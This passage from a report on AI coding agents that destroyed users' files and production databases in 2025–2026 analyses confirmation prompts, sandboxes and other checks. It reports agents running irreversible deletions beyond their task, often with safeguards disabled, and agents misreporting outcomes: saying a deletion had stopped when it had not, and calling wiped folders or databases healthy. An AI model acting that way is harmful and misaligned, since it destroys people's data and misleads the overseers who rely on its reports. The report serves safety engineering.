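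Sebastien Guillemot's loss in the same month is harder for any check to catch. He had asked Claude to write a script that would clear up the junk that agents leave in `/tmp`. To check that the script was safe, Claude tested whether it recognized the home directory as dangerous, and it did. But the test's own clean-up step reused the variable that held the dangerous path and began deleting his 700 GB home directory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Guillemot stopped the process too late but rebuilt most of the data from version control, session logs and other traces. Anthropic's software had switched the session from Claude Fable to the weaker Opus 4.8 before the test, and Tom's Hardware thinks this contributed. It may have, but people also reuse variables by mistake.

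### GPT-5.6 and `$HOME`

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files while running in Codex. Two developers had already complained publicly about files they could not get back, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. Thibault Sottiaux, who is responsible for Codex at OpenAI, wrote that the company had investigated "a handful of reports". His statement, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), gives three circumstances in which the deletions most commonly occurred:

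- The user had turned on full access and was running Codex with no sandbox and no automatic reviewer.
- The model tried to override the `HOME` variable to define a temporary directory.
- The model then made "an honest mistake" and deleted `$HOME` itself.

Sottiaux did not specify the commands. The invented example above fits his description, but other sequences would too. Mynavi News interprets the description differently, saying the model confused changing the variable with deleting the folder it refers to. Mynavi also says all three circumstances must hold, whereas Sottiaux's "most commonly" allows for deletions that happened in other ways.

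OpenAI's account is better evidence than most reports, because the company could examine several cases and had little to gain from admitting a fault in its own model. It establishes that the deletions happened and roughly how, but not how rare they were. OpenAI called them extremely rare without publishing a count of sessions, and its investigation covered only users who had reported a loss.

OpenAI also said that this should not happen even with every protection turned off. It promised more safeguards, documentation that steers users to safer modes, and a post-mortem within days. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI had already warned about the model taking destructive actions without asking, which a later section covers.

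Codex's default sandbox would have prevented the deletion, but Full Access removed the sandbox without leaving any minimum protection in place. Codex could still have stopped the command, but only by checking what `$HOME` meant in the shell that was about to run it. A check that took the value from the model's earlier command would have repeated the model's mistake and resolved `$HOME` to the temporary folder.

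### Opus 5.5 and the C: drive

The most recent of these cases is the most relevant to a confirmation floor, because Claude Code already had one. Zac Cook sells mortgages in the United States and automates nearly all his work with Claude Code. Lautier reports in *Claude Code vide le disque C d'un utilisateur, son NAS le sauve* that Cook had run it unattended in bypass mode for hours at a time without trouble since Opus 4.6. On the night of 6 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ran a malformed PowerShell command that deleted the contents of his C: drive. He recovered about 98% of his files from a network storage device that made a full copy of the computer every evening.

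The cause is uncertain. Life.ru's *«Это же безумие»: Нейросеть самостоятельно удалила жёсткий диск разработчика* describes the syntax error as Cook's preliminary assessment, while Bliźniuk (2026), in *Claude skasował cały dysk programisty. Anthropic ma dla niego jedną poradę*, attributes the same explanation to Anthropic. Neither article includes the command.

Cook said he had turned the checks off because they made him feel watched like a child. He also argued that the product should have a built-in hard stop against deleting the operating system, and Claude Code does have one.

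#### The prompt that survives bypass mode

Claude Code's prompt for "critical paths", described earlier, covers `rm` and `rmdir` commands. According to Anthropic, the check behind it also inspects nested commands and short scripts passed to another shell, so it catches `bash -c 'rm -rf ~'`. If the check cannot determine how the shell will interpret a command, it treats the command as a possible deletion and triggers the prompt. When a path depends on a variable that might be empty, the prompt includes instructions for the agent to rewrite the command so that the shell stops with an error if the variable is empty.

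Since version 2.1.281, the prompt has shown a two-minute countdown in the terminal. If nobody responds, Claude Code rejects the deletion, tells the agent what to do instead and lets it continue. After three unanswered prompts, it stops asking and rejects further deletions of this kind immediately. By December the same prompt also appeared in auto mode, which in September had left these deletions to the automatic reviewer. Even with Cook away, Claude Code would therefore have rejected the deletion after two minutes, provided it recognized the command.

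On Windows, Claude Code applies a stricter rule when the agent uses its PowerShell tool. It refuses to run `Remove-Item` on a drive root or the home directory in every mode, and the user can't approve the command. From version 2.1.283, the same applies to `rmdir` when PowerShell passes it to `cmd`.

#### Why it did not stop this deletion

Anthropic had released that second check before Cook's loss. Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026), a vendor's list of changes to Claude Code, dates version 2.1.288 to 2 October, four days before the loss. Nobody outside Anthropic can say why the floor failed without the command, the log and Cook's version number, but its documented limits suggest some possible causes.

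Cook's copy may have been out of date. The agent may also have started PowerShell from the Unix-style shell tool. In that tool, the critical-path check covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, and Anthropic warns that other commands can delete the same folders.

The third possibility is that the checks couldn't recognize the target in the malformed command. They would have refused a plain `Remove-Item C:\`, so if they were current and running, the text probably didn't show the root of C: in a form they recognized. PowerShell could have filled in the path from a variable only when the command ran, or broken quotation marks could have produced it. This explanation fits both Cook's account and the earlier Windows cases, but that doesn't rule out the other two.

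Later releases are further evidence that the checks had gaps. According to Morph, a release on 12 November fixed a fault in which Claude Code checked an `rm` command against the wrong folder, so a dangerous deletion could run without a prompt in bypass mode. Four days later, Claude Code began prompting before running more PowerShell commands in that mode.

Cook could not have turned off the deletion prompt with the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`, which users can now set before they start the program. The variable requires version 2.1.311, which, by Morph's dates, was released between 22 October and 6 November, after Cook had lost his files. It also leaves the PowerShell refusals in place.

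Anthropic made the variable fairly hard to set by accident. Claude Code ignores it in settings files, so a downloaded project can't turn it on, and it has no effect on a session that the agent starts. Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments whose contents the user doesn't need to keep, such as a disposable container, and that is a reasonable use. The risk is that people will use it on ordinary laptops, as they did with the first flag.

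#### Whether auto mode would have blocked it

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to Cook on X that auto mode would almost certainly have blocked the command. This is plausible because Anthropic's rules require the automatic reviewer to block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. They also require it to block a forced recursive deletion whose target is a variable that the conversation never defines, until the agent writes out the actual path. Bypass mode has no equivalent check for a `Remove-Item` command whose entire target is a variable.

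But if the command named a harmless folder and the quotation marks broke only at run time, the reviewer would have had to spot the error in the syntax. A commenter in the Cursor thread *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* likewise pointed out that human review works only if the reader mentally expands the command as `cmd` would. A model may do this better than a tired person, though in Cook's case a model also wrote the faulty line. Cherny may have seen the actual command, but he was also recommending his own product. A later section covers auto mode's measured performance.

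#### A deletion that nobody could stop

In another Windows case, in October 2026, a user asked Claude Code to analyze a machine-learning competition, and one of the helper agents it started decided to clear the temporary files. A faulty command deleted 116 GB of personal files and projects over about 50 minutes, according to CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026), which relies on the user's report on GitHub.

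The user noticed and told Claude Code to stop. It replied that it had stopped the task, but the deletion continued. Claude Code then checked that the main folders, such as Documents and Downloads, were still there and concluded that nothing was damaged, but the folders were empty. Some projects survived in online repositories. The stop order may have ended the agent's task without ending the separate process that was deleting the files, but CNews provides no log that would confirm this. It also doesn't say which permission mode was on.

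### What the floor would have to check

Few legitimate tasks require an agent to delete a home directory or the root of a drive, so a confirmation prompt for these deletions would be rare and users would have good reason to read it. They would also need little technical judgment to answer it. Almost anyone who had asked for a cache to be cleared would say no to "This will delete everything on D:", whereas Lemkin would have needed to know what a database push could do.

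The approval prompt has to state the consequence of the command. LovesWorkin's command begins with three harmless folders, so a person in a hurry could approve it if the prompt showed only the command text. Claude Code's current prompt lists the critical path as the reason for requesting approval, which draws attention to the dangerous part of the command.

For each of the main cases, the table shows whether the command revealed its target, whether a person was there to refuse, and whether the floor would have prevented the loss. The table assumes the floor covers home directories and drive roots and resolves the path before asking.

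| Case | Was the target readable in the command? | Would a person have been there to refuse? | Would the floor have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity, D: drive | Yes, `d:\` | Probably | Yes, if the reported command is right |
| Claude Code, December 2025 | Yes, as `~/` | Probably | Yes |
| GPT-5.6, `$HOME` | Only as a variable | Differs by user | Yes, if the check used the new shell's value |
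| Opus 5, user profile | Yes, in Unix spelling | Unknown | Yes, if the check recognized the spelling |
| Guillemot, 700 GB | Probably only inside the test | Yes, he tried to stop it | Only if the check also covered the test's own commands |
| Opus 5.5, C: drive | Command unpublished | No | Probably, because an unanswered prompt becomes a refusal |
| Helper agent, 116 GB | Command unpublished | Yes, he tried to stop it | Unclear |

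These are the strongest cases in this report for a confirmation floor, but they depend on that assumption about the path. A floor that only searched the text for `C:\` or `/Users/mia` would have missed the GPT-5.6 deletions and the collapsed quotation marks on Windows, which have the best evidence behind them because vendors have acknowledged that they recur.

Working out the path reliably is hard because the check must reproduce every quirk of the shell that will run the command. Anthropic's series of fixes shows how long that can take. A simpler rule is to reject any recursive deletion whose target is not a complete, literal path. The agent then resolves the variable in one step and deletes the named folder in the next, which takes a few seconds and no human attention. The program can compare the literal path with its list and prompt a person only when they match. On Windows, it would also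 have to ban deletions that pass through a second shell, since a literal path in PowerShell can still be cut short when it is passed to `cmd`.

Claude Code's list includes the home directory but not the folders inside it, so in bypass mode `rm -rf ~/Documents` normally runs without a prompt, even when the path is read correctly. This may have happened in the 116 GB case, since the main folders were still in place and only their contents were gone. Adding personal folders to the list would be sensible and would cause few extra interruptions, because agents seldom need to empty them. But many developers also store their projects there, and the more subfolders the list covers, the more often it will stop an agent from deleting what the user asked it to delete.

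## Ordinary commands that destroyed files outside their target

Working out the full path before each deletion would have caught most of the accidents in the previous section, where the command pointed at the wrong folder. That check would not have prevented the loss in September 2026, when Claude Code deleted a test folder it had named correctly and also deleted 48,218 working files stored elsewhere. In two other cases, the agent ran no delete command but lost most of the files it was moving or renaming.

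### Links out of a test copy

The developer in the September case maintained software for analyzing historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, he gave Claude Code eleven repair jobs and told it to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten jobs went smoothly. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", a test copy of the project, which required clearing out the old copy first.

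The old mirror held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, according to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*. A junction is a Windows folder that has no contents of its own but points to another folder on the same computer, so a program that opens it sees the other folder's files. Junctions let a test copy use large data folders without duplicating them.

Claude Code wrote a Python script to remove the old mirror. The script was supposed to avoid following symbolic links, but it treated junctions, a different kind of pointer, as normal folders, so it followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including the 7,332 it was meant to delete. Claude Code then noticed the damage and told the developer, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

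In an invented example of how this happens, the test copy `mirror` contains one file, `notes.txt`, and one junction, `data`, which points to the folder `live`. The `live` folder contains two other files.

| Step | Contents of `mirror` | Contents of `live` |
|---|---|---|
| Before the script starts | `notes.txt`, `data` (junction) | `prices.csv`, `model.py` |
| It deletes `mirror\notes.txt` | `data` | `prices.csv`, `model.py` |
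| It finds that `data` is not a symbolic link and opens it | `data` | `prices.csv`, `model.py` |
| It deletes `mirror\data\prices.csv` | `data` | `model.py` |
| It deletes `mirror\data\model.py` | `data` | Nothing |
| It removes `data`, then `mirror` | Folder gone | Nothing |

Every path the script deletes begins with `mirror\`. A check that compared those paths with a list of protected folders would find no match unless it first resolved the junction, which turns `mirror\data\prices.csv` into `live\prices.csv`.

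Python's usual test for a symbolic link, `os.path.islink`, returns false for a junction, and Python had no separate test for junctions until version 3.12. The press reports don't reproduce Claude Code's script, but a script that relied on `os.path.islink` would fail in this way. Python's standard function for deleting a folder, `shutil.rmtree`, has handled junctions safely since version 3.8, so the agent would probably have done better to use it than to write its own script, even though that script looked more careful.

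Ordinary software can make the same mistake. *Junction addon directories have their contents nuked*, a bug report for the 3D graphics program Blender, describes how version 3.2.1 could delete the files behind a junction while loading preferences from an earlier version.

All of this comes from the developer's own account and the logs he posted on Reddit. He had deleted the post by 25 September, when TechRadar published *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. TechRadar, Centrum.cz and the Argentine news site Infobae don't report which permission mode he was using. Auto mode is a reasonable guess, since Anthropic had made it the default on most individual and team plans in August, but he could have changed the setting.

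If auto mode was on, its automatic reviewer had limited means to help. When Anthropic launched the mode in March, the reviewer allowed file operations in the working directory and did not receive the output of the agent's commands, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*. Anthropic withheld the output so that text planted in a file or web page could not influence the reviewer, but any list of the junctions would also have appeared there. If the design was unchanged in September, the reviewer could have checked the script without any information that the mirror was full of links.

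### Moves into a folder that did not exist

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost files in July 2025 while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, in a test folder on a Windows computer. He asked it to rename the folder and move everything in it to a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". Gemini tried to create the new folder one level up, then ran commands to move the files there. Afterwards it could not find them in either place.

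Gupta's write-up explains the loss as a chain of overwrites. If the destination is an existing folder, a move command puts the file inside it, but if the destination doesn't exist, the command renames the file to the destination name. Suppose an agent is using the Unix command `mv` to put three text files in a folder called `archive`, one level up. Its program rejects the command that would create the folder, but the agent still moves the files one at a time.

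| Command | Left in the working folder | One level up |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir ../archive` (rejected) | `a.txt`, `b.txt`, `c.txt` | No `archive` |
| `mv a.txt ../archive` | `b.txt`, `c.txt` | A file named `archive` with the text of `a.txt` |
| `mv b.txt ../archive` | `c.txt` | The file `archive`, now with the text of `b.txt` |
| `mv c.txt ../archive` | Nothing | The file `archive`, now with the text of `c.txt` |

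None of the three `mv` commands reports an error, and the working folder is empty afterward, so the agent sees the same result it would if the job had gone well.

It is doubtful that this happened to Gupta. In a passage quoted in the Hacker News discussion of the case (copied on the site frontpage), he wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command involved and had worked out the explanation with AI's help. One commenter there pointed out that Gemini had moved the files with a wildcard, `move *`, and that Windows rejects such a command when the destination is not a folder. Another noted that a chain of overwrites should leave one file with the new folder's name, and that Gupta's output showed no such file. A third believed that Windows would have created the missing folder automatically.

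Press coverage left out these doubts. A Mashable article quoted on Slashdot reported, citing the write-up, that only the last file had survived. Google did not respond to Mashable before publication.

Gemini's explanation was that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently". This is another after-the-fact reconstruction, and it doesn't explain why Gemini could move files one level up if a restriction stopped it from creating a folder there. The same restriction should have stopped both. Gemini also reported that it could not search outside the project directory. If so, it could run a command that sent files out of the directory but could not look for them afterwards.

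It is also unclear which commands Gupta approved. Gemini CLI normally asked before running a shell command, unless the user had allowed commands of that kind or turned the prompts off, so he may have approved some or all of them. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1178* links to his bug report and to what he presented as the full conversation. If that record shows that he approved the move, the loss happened under per-command approval and is not evidence against auto-approval.

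*Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a report from a Cursor user, is a clearer example of overwriting. The user had asked the agent to rename several hundred photographs on a Mac but keep their sequence numbers. The agent wrote a loop that took each number from `BASH_REMATCH`, a variable that the bash shell fills in when it matches a pattern. The Mac was running a different shell, zsh, which left the variable empty, so every photograph got the same new name and replaced the one before it. Of the 883 files, one remained, at about 50 KB. The user had also told the agent to leave about 250 other files in the folder alone, and it did.

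### Prompts that would have matched the request

The surrounding program could have intercepted the command in all three cases. In the junction case, it could have done so only when the agent started the script, because the script itself ran the deletions.

The danger was much harder to recognize. The script targeted the mirror, which the developer did want cleared, and included a precaution against links that would have reassured most readers. The danger came from 614 junctions on the disk, all of which a search would have found. In Gupta's case, the danger depended on whether a folder existed. To recognize it, the Cursor user would have needed to know how two shells differ. No floor that checks for deletions would have caught either of these last two cases, and a floor that required approval for every move or rename would interrupt people all day.

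An approval prompt would have shown the user a request to do what they had just asked for. "Delete the old test copy" was a necessary part of the eleventh job, and "move these files" was almost exactly Gupta's instruction. Even an attentive user would probably have approved, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's prompts.

Judged by the four questions, an ordinary confirmation prompt would not have prevented any of these losses, but one that showed the consequences might have. "This will delete 55,550 files, and 48,218 of them are outside the test copy" would have stopped a developer who had told the agent to leave the live files alone. But a program that can identify those outside files can usually fix the problem without asking anyone.

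### Checks that don't need a person

Before deleting a folder, a program can search it for links and check where each one leads. It can then remove the links without deleting the files they lead to, and delete the rest of the folder. In the example above, `live` would keep both its files.

This works only if the agent deletes through a tool that does the search. An agent can bypass the search by writing its own script, as Claude Code did. A sandbox that lets the agent write only to the test copy also stops scripts from deleting files elsewhere, if the operating system enforces the limit. Windows checks permissions on the actual file, whichever path a program used to reach it, so it would block the deletion of `live\prices.csv` through the junction.

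Counting deletions is a cruder check, but it works even if nobody has thought of junctions. The old mirror had 7,332 files of its own, and the script deleted more than seven times as many. A program that recorded the expected number of deletions and paused the script once it exceeded that number would have saved at least 40,000 live files. At the script's average speed, the pause would have come after about 14 seconds.

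It could still have lost several thousand live files, because the script may have entered a junction before it finished with the mirror. Counting everything first avoids this, but only if the count follows links the way the deletion does. A count that correctly skipped the junctions would have come to 7,332 and made the script look safe.

The threshold is also difficult to choose. Agents routinely delete and rebuild the folder of downloaded packages in web projects, which often holds tens of thousands of files. A rule that required approval above 10,000 files would produce many prompts that users learn to dismiss. Comparing the count with what the task should involve gives fewer false alarms, but somebody has to supply the expected number. A program could get that number for a test copy from the files stored in it, but there may be no sensible number for a vaguer request, such as freeing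 some disk space.

For moves and renames, the most useful check is whether the previous step worked. Every command returns a number when it finishes, and zero means success. In `mkdir ../archive && mv a.txt ../archive`, the `&&` runs the second command only if the first returned zero, so a failed `mkdir` leaves `a.txt` where it was. The agent's program could likewise stop a sequence after an error, and it also has to pass the error on to the model. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion had seen coding agents that couldn't detect whether a command had failed, which is a fault in the program rather than in the model's judgment.

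With the option `-n`, `mv` won't overwrite an existing file. In the three-file example, the first file would have been renamed `archive` and the other two would have stayed put. On Linux, the option `-t` makes `mv` treat the destination as a folder, so all three moves would have failed harmlessly. But a model may leave these options out, as another commenter said of a similar precaution. It is more reliable for the program to add `-n` itself or reject any bulk move without it.

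A reply in the Cursor thread, apparently from the company's staff, recommended a dry run for bulk renames, in which the agent prints each old name beside its new one and checks for duplicate new names before renaming anything. The list would have shown 883 identical destinations, which one line of code can detect. Renaming two photographs first and then counting them would have revealed the same fault while destroying only one picture. The reply also told users not to let bulk moves run automatically and suggested Cursor's Plan Mode for unfamiliar tasks, but acknowledged that only an instruction to the model restricts shell commands in that mode.

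### Why a local Git repository is not a backup

Craig's project was under version control with Git, which records successive versions of a project's files. Git keeps those records in a hidden folder named `.git`, normally inside the project. The script deleted three parts of it:

- `objects`, which holds the contents of every saved version
- `refs`, which records the latest version on each line of work
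- `logs`, which records where those lines of work pointed earlier

The index, Git's list of tracked files, survived with 7,221 paths. But the objects that store file contents were gone, so Git could list the files' names but not restore their contents.

A local Git repository is a good way to undo an agent's ordinary mistakes. Several people in the Hacker News discussion described agents that had deleted a whole source file when asked to remove one function or test, and said that saving to Git before each request made this harmless. A repository would also have helped the Cursor user. The reply in that thread suggested creating one even for a folder of photographs, since Git would have kept a copy of each picture when the agent overwrote the originals.

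But `.git` is on the same disk as the project, and the agent has the same permissions for both. Anything that deletes the whole project folder is likely to delete its history too. In July 2025, more than a year before Craig lost his `.git` folder, another participant in the discussion pointed out that an agent could destroy `.git` as easily as any other folder. Infobae also distinguished between a repository and an independent backup when it reported the case.

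According to TechRadar, the prevailing view among Reddit users was that Craig should have been pushing his work regularly to a remote service such as GitHub. That would have kept a copy of the history where the script couldn't delete it, but it might not have restored most of the files. Git was tracking 7,221 paths, and the script deleted 48,218 live files. Even if those included every tracked file, about 41,000 were not in the current tracked version. Some of those were Git's own objects, and many of the others may have been market data, which developers often keep out of Git because of its size.

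A remote repository also contains only what someone has saved and pushed, and an agent that has the password may be able to overwrite it. An ordinary backup of the whole disk, like Zac Cook's nightly copy, covers untracked files too. The backup needs to be out of the agent's reach, and it needs to keep older versions because a copy that mirrors the disk will delete the same files the next time it runs.

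## Production databases mistaken for test ones

Many database commands do not name the database they will change, whereas a file-deletion command usually gives some clue to the folder it will empty. The program instead reads the target from a settings file or from a state file, which records what the project owns. Developers run such commands on disposable test databases every day, and the commands look the same when they reach the live system. Replit's agent had only one database to work on, but in three cases from 2026, a connection setting or a state file directed a routine command at live data that the agent was not supposed to delete.

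### One reset with two settings files

A program connects to its database using a connection string, a line of text with the server's address, the database's name, and usually a username and password. Developers tend to keep this line in a file called `.env`, separate from the code, so that each copy of a project can use its own database.

In an invented example, an online shop is built with Prisma, a tool that programs use to query a database and change its structure. The command `npx prisma migrate reset --force` erases the database. According to Prisma's documentation, it then creates a new database with the same name, applies all the project's migrations (saved changes to the database's structure) and runs seed scripts, which insert starter data. The shop's developer has two copies of the project, one left over from an urgent repair.

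| | Everyday copy | Copy from the urgent repair |
|---|---|---|
| Address in `.env` | `localhost:5432/dev_db` | `db.shop.example:5432/shop` |
| Command | `npx prisma migrate reset --force` | `npx prisma migrate reset --force` |
| Customers before | 20 invented ones | 12,000 real ones |
| Message afterwards | Database reset successful | Database reset successful |
| Customers afterwards | 20 invented ones | 20 invented ones |

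A check that reads only the command can't distinguish the two columns. The check also has to read the `.env` file, and even that may give the wrong answer, because a variable already set in the shell usually takes priority over the file.

Without `--force`, Prisma displays the target before it continues. A guide hosted on Mintlify shows the prompt, which names the database "dev_db" at "localhost:5432" and warns that all data will be lost. "Localhost" means the developer's own computer, so a developer who sees that prompt has good reason to feel reassured. A remote address is often harder to interpret. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, the Railway customer azarapersi gave the address of a live business database as `maglev.proxy.rlwy.net:55673`. A test database hosted by the same company could have an address that looks just like that one.

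### DataTalks.Club and the restored state file

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data and machine-learning engineering. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another project's website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, explains that he added the new site to the infrastructure of the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the two apart. It was running in bypass mode, as he said in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

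He managed that infrastructure with Terraform, a tool that creates, changes and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform's state file records which real resource belongs to each entry in the description. Suppose the description contains one database, `main`, which the state file links to a real database at AWS. `terraform plan` then shows nothing to create. Without the state file, Terraform has no record of the real database, so the plan includes creating a second one.

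`terraform destroy` deletes whatever the state file lists. The same command can therefore delete an accidental duplicate, the original, or nothing, depending on what the file contains.

Grigorev had recently changed laptops. He believed his state file was in shared storage, but it was on the old machine, so Terraform's plan proposed about a hundred new resources where he expected five or six. Claude Code started applying the plan before he had taken this in. He stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates, leave production alone and show him the list first.

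While Claude Code removed duplicates through AWS's command-line tool, Grigorev copied over an archive of the Terraform folder from his old laptop. He pointed the agent to the archive, which it was supposed to use for comparison. Claude Code instead unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the production state file replaced the new one without Grigorev noticing. The agent then proposed finishing the job with `terraform destroy`, which it described as cleaner than deleting the resources through the command-line tool.

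Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop that made the automation misidentify which infrastructure was real. That mistake, a missing state file, explains the duplicates, but `terraform destroy` didn't endanger the database until the archive restored the correct file. If the agent had run the command earlier, it would have deleted only duplicates.

#### What Grigorev agreed to

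Grigorev saw the proposal to run `terraform destroy` and accepted it because, he wrote, it had looked logical. He told Rootly that his reaction was "Let's nuke it".

Grigorev probably never saw the plan, the list of resources that Terraform was about to delete. By default, `terraform destroy` prints this list and waits for the user to type "yes". But in his timeline, Grigorev attributes the loss to a Terraform "auto-approve" command, which skips the wait for confirmation. Neither account mentions a list at this point. His new rules included reviewing every plan himself.

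His consent therefore didn't protect the database. A Claude Code permission prompt that showed only `terraform destroy` wouldn't have protected it either, because he had just accepted that command in the conversation.

The full list might have stopped him, since earlier that evening he had noticed that a plan was about twenty times longer than it should have been. But he was now expecting a long list of deletions. Terraform labels each resource by its entry in the description, and the duplicates came from the same description as the originals, so "`main` will be destroyed" could have meant either one. Their IDs would have differed, but only a careful reader would have checked them. A warning that the database held two and a half years of students' work would have been much harder to misread.

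#### The missing backups

The command deleted the course platform's database, private network, servers and load balancers. Grigorev was calm at first because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m., but those backups had disappeared along with the database. AWS can keep backups when a customer deletes a database. Its support staff told him, however, that the deletion request had covered everything.

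He upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and got a reply within 40 minutes. AWS found a snapshot that wasn't visible in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. Without the snapshot, he would have permanently lost the records of all the older courses.

### Claude Opus 5 and a comparison that erased 22 tables

In July 2026 a developer who ran a personal website comparing software tools asked Claude Opus 5 to rework its comparison pages. The developer had connected the agent directly to the site's live database, hosted on Supabase, according to the Russian security news site SecurityLab, which followed the developer's Reddit post. The agent was running in Claude Code's Ultracode mode and could run commands on its own and fix problems in the database's structure and content. SecurityLab doesn't name the permission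 setting, but it describes a setup without manual confirmation, so some form of auto-approval was evidently on.

The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure and prints the differences. One version can come from the project's migrations folder. To find out what structure those files produce, Prisma has to run them somewhere:

1. It takes a disposable "shadow" database and empties it.
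2. It applies every migration in order.
3. It reads the resulting structure and compares it with the other version.

Prisma's *About the shadow database* explains that Prisma normally creates this disposable database itself, but the user must supply an address when a hosting service doesn't allow that. Opus 5 set `--shadow-database-url` to the address of the production database, so Prisma emptied production and rebuilt its tables without data from an outdated migrations folder. The tables for blog posts and access keys were missing entirely because the old migrations did not include them.

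AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes an agent that destroyed a developer's database on 28 July. The developer saw only ordinary progress reports until the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. Soon afterwards, it wrote that it had destroyed the database. The developer complained that this took ten minutes. The loss affected all 22 tables, which had held nearly 130 entries on tools, 21 comparison setups, user accounts, reviews and likes. Backups restored only part of this data. The developer recovered some of the rest from other sources and had to rebuild and refill parts of the site.

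#### The same mistake elsewhere

Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published 18 days earlier, describes the same accident at greater length. Wisp sells blogging software, and the article ends with an advertisement, but it draws on the agent's session log and the database's own records. A developer had left a `.env` file with full production credentials in a spare copy of the project. Claude Code, working in that copy, used the credentials. Its `migrate diff` command used the variable `$PROD` for both the database to inspect and the shadow database.

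Just before running the command, the agent had written "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes". Afterwards it reported that production was completely healthy. The first returning user got a new account 72 seconds after the command ran. The agent's note suggests the model treated the command as a harmless inspection, and a person who judged it by its name could easily have done the same.

People have also made this mistake with no agent reported to be involved. azarapersi wrote that they "ran" the command that erased the business database on Railway, and did not mention an agent. There were no backups, and Railway said in an automated reply that it could not restore the data.

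Prisma's documentation warns against using one address for both the main and the shadow database. In Wisp's case, a program could have enforced that warning by comparing two options in the same command. The Railway command included only the shadow address, so the program would have had to look up the main address in the project's settings.

#### Prisma's consent guard

Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* (2025) introduced a confirmation step for coding agents eleven months before the Opus 5 case. Prisma detects whether an agent such as Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini CLI has started it and, if so, requires the user's explicit confirmation before running `migrate reset`, even with `--force`.

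The guard is built into the database tool and requires the user's confirmation even when the agent is in bypass mode. Its main weakness is that it relies on the agent to explain the command to the user and relay the answer, so it can fail if the agent misreports either.

The guard almost certainly didn't activate in the Opus 5 case, in which `migrate diff` emptied the 22 tables. Reports of the case don't give the developer's version of Prisma, but even an up-to-date copy would probably have run the command. The guard covered `migrate reset` and the `--force-reset` option of `db push`, a command that makes the database match the code. On 17 July, eleven days before the incident, Prisma (2026) extended it to `db push --accept-data-loss` and announced that an agent could no longer "opt into data loss without explicit user consent".

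Will Madden confirmed the gap two days later in a post on Prisma's blog, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026). Madden wrote that Prisma wipes a shadow database at the start of every run, without a confirmation prompt. The agent therefore did not need to bypass the guard or invent the user's consent.

Prisma understandably left this command out, since erasing the shadow database is a normal part of the comparison and a prompt on every run would annoy everyone who had set it up correctly. A real shadow database contains few or no rows, because migrations mostly create structure, so Prisma could prompt only when it finds a substantial amount of data at the shadow address.

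Madden argues that warnings don't restrain agents, partly because the error message often includes the option that skips the warning. He cites a case in which an agent asked to add one field dropped 87 tables, after a `.env` file had pointed its tool at production. Prisma 8 therefore has no reset command and no shadow database. It calculates migrations by comparing two descriptions, without connecting to any database. This design would have prevented the Opus 5 and Wisp losses without a confirmation prompt.

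Madden overstates the protection in Prisma 8 by claiming that it also stops a migration when the connection string is wrong. Each database carries a marker with its current version, and a migration runs only if that marker matches the version it starts from. This protects a live database whose version differs from the test copy's. Just after a release, the two will usually be at the same version, so the check wouldn't stop the migration.

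### Bruno Lemos and the clean-up after a test

On 13 July 2026, the software engineer Bruno Lemos asked GPT-5.6 Sol to generate seed data for local testing. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* (2026) reports that the agent ran the project's tests and then started a clean-up, which executed `TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE`. The project had a separate setting for its test database's address, but it pointed to the live database, hosted at Neon.

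Automated tests often empty their tables so that each run starts from the same state. `TRUNCATE` deletes every row in a table, and with `CASCADE` it also empties every table that refers to it. In many products, orders, messages and preferences all refer to a user, so running this command on the users table can clear most of a database.

Lemos posted on X that the model had deleted his "whole production database" and that no other model had ever done this to him, according to NoCode.tech. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) describes a screenshot in which the model wrote that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". If the tests themselves contained the `TRUNCATE`, anyone who ran them with the same settings would have caused the same loss. The agent's mistake would then have been to run them when Lemos had asked only for data, without checking which database they connected to.

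Antipov (2026), in *Пользователи GPT-5.6 столкнулись с удалением личных файлов и баз данных*, writes that Lemos had given the agent Full Access, Codex's bypass mode. That is plausible, though Antipov may have applied OpenAI's general explanation of the GPT-5.6 deletions to Lemos's case. That explanation, which Willison quoted, concerned deletions of `$HOME` and doesn't account for mistaking a production database for a test one.

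Lemos's quoted post gives no sign that he saw the clean-up command before it ran. Neither Antipov nor the AI Incident Database reports whether Lemos recovered the data. He may have been able to, since Neon can usually restore a database to an earlier point in time.

### A prompt that identifies the live system

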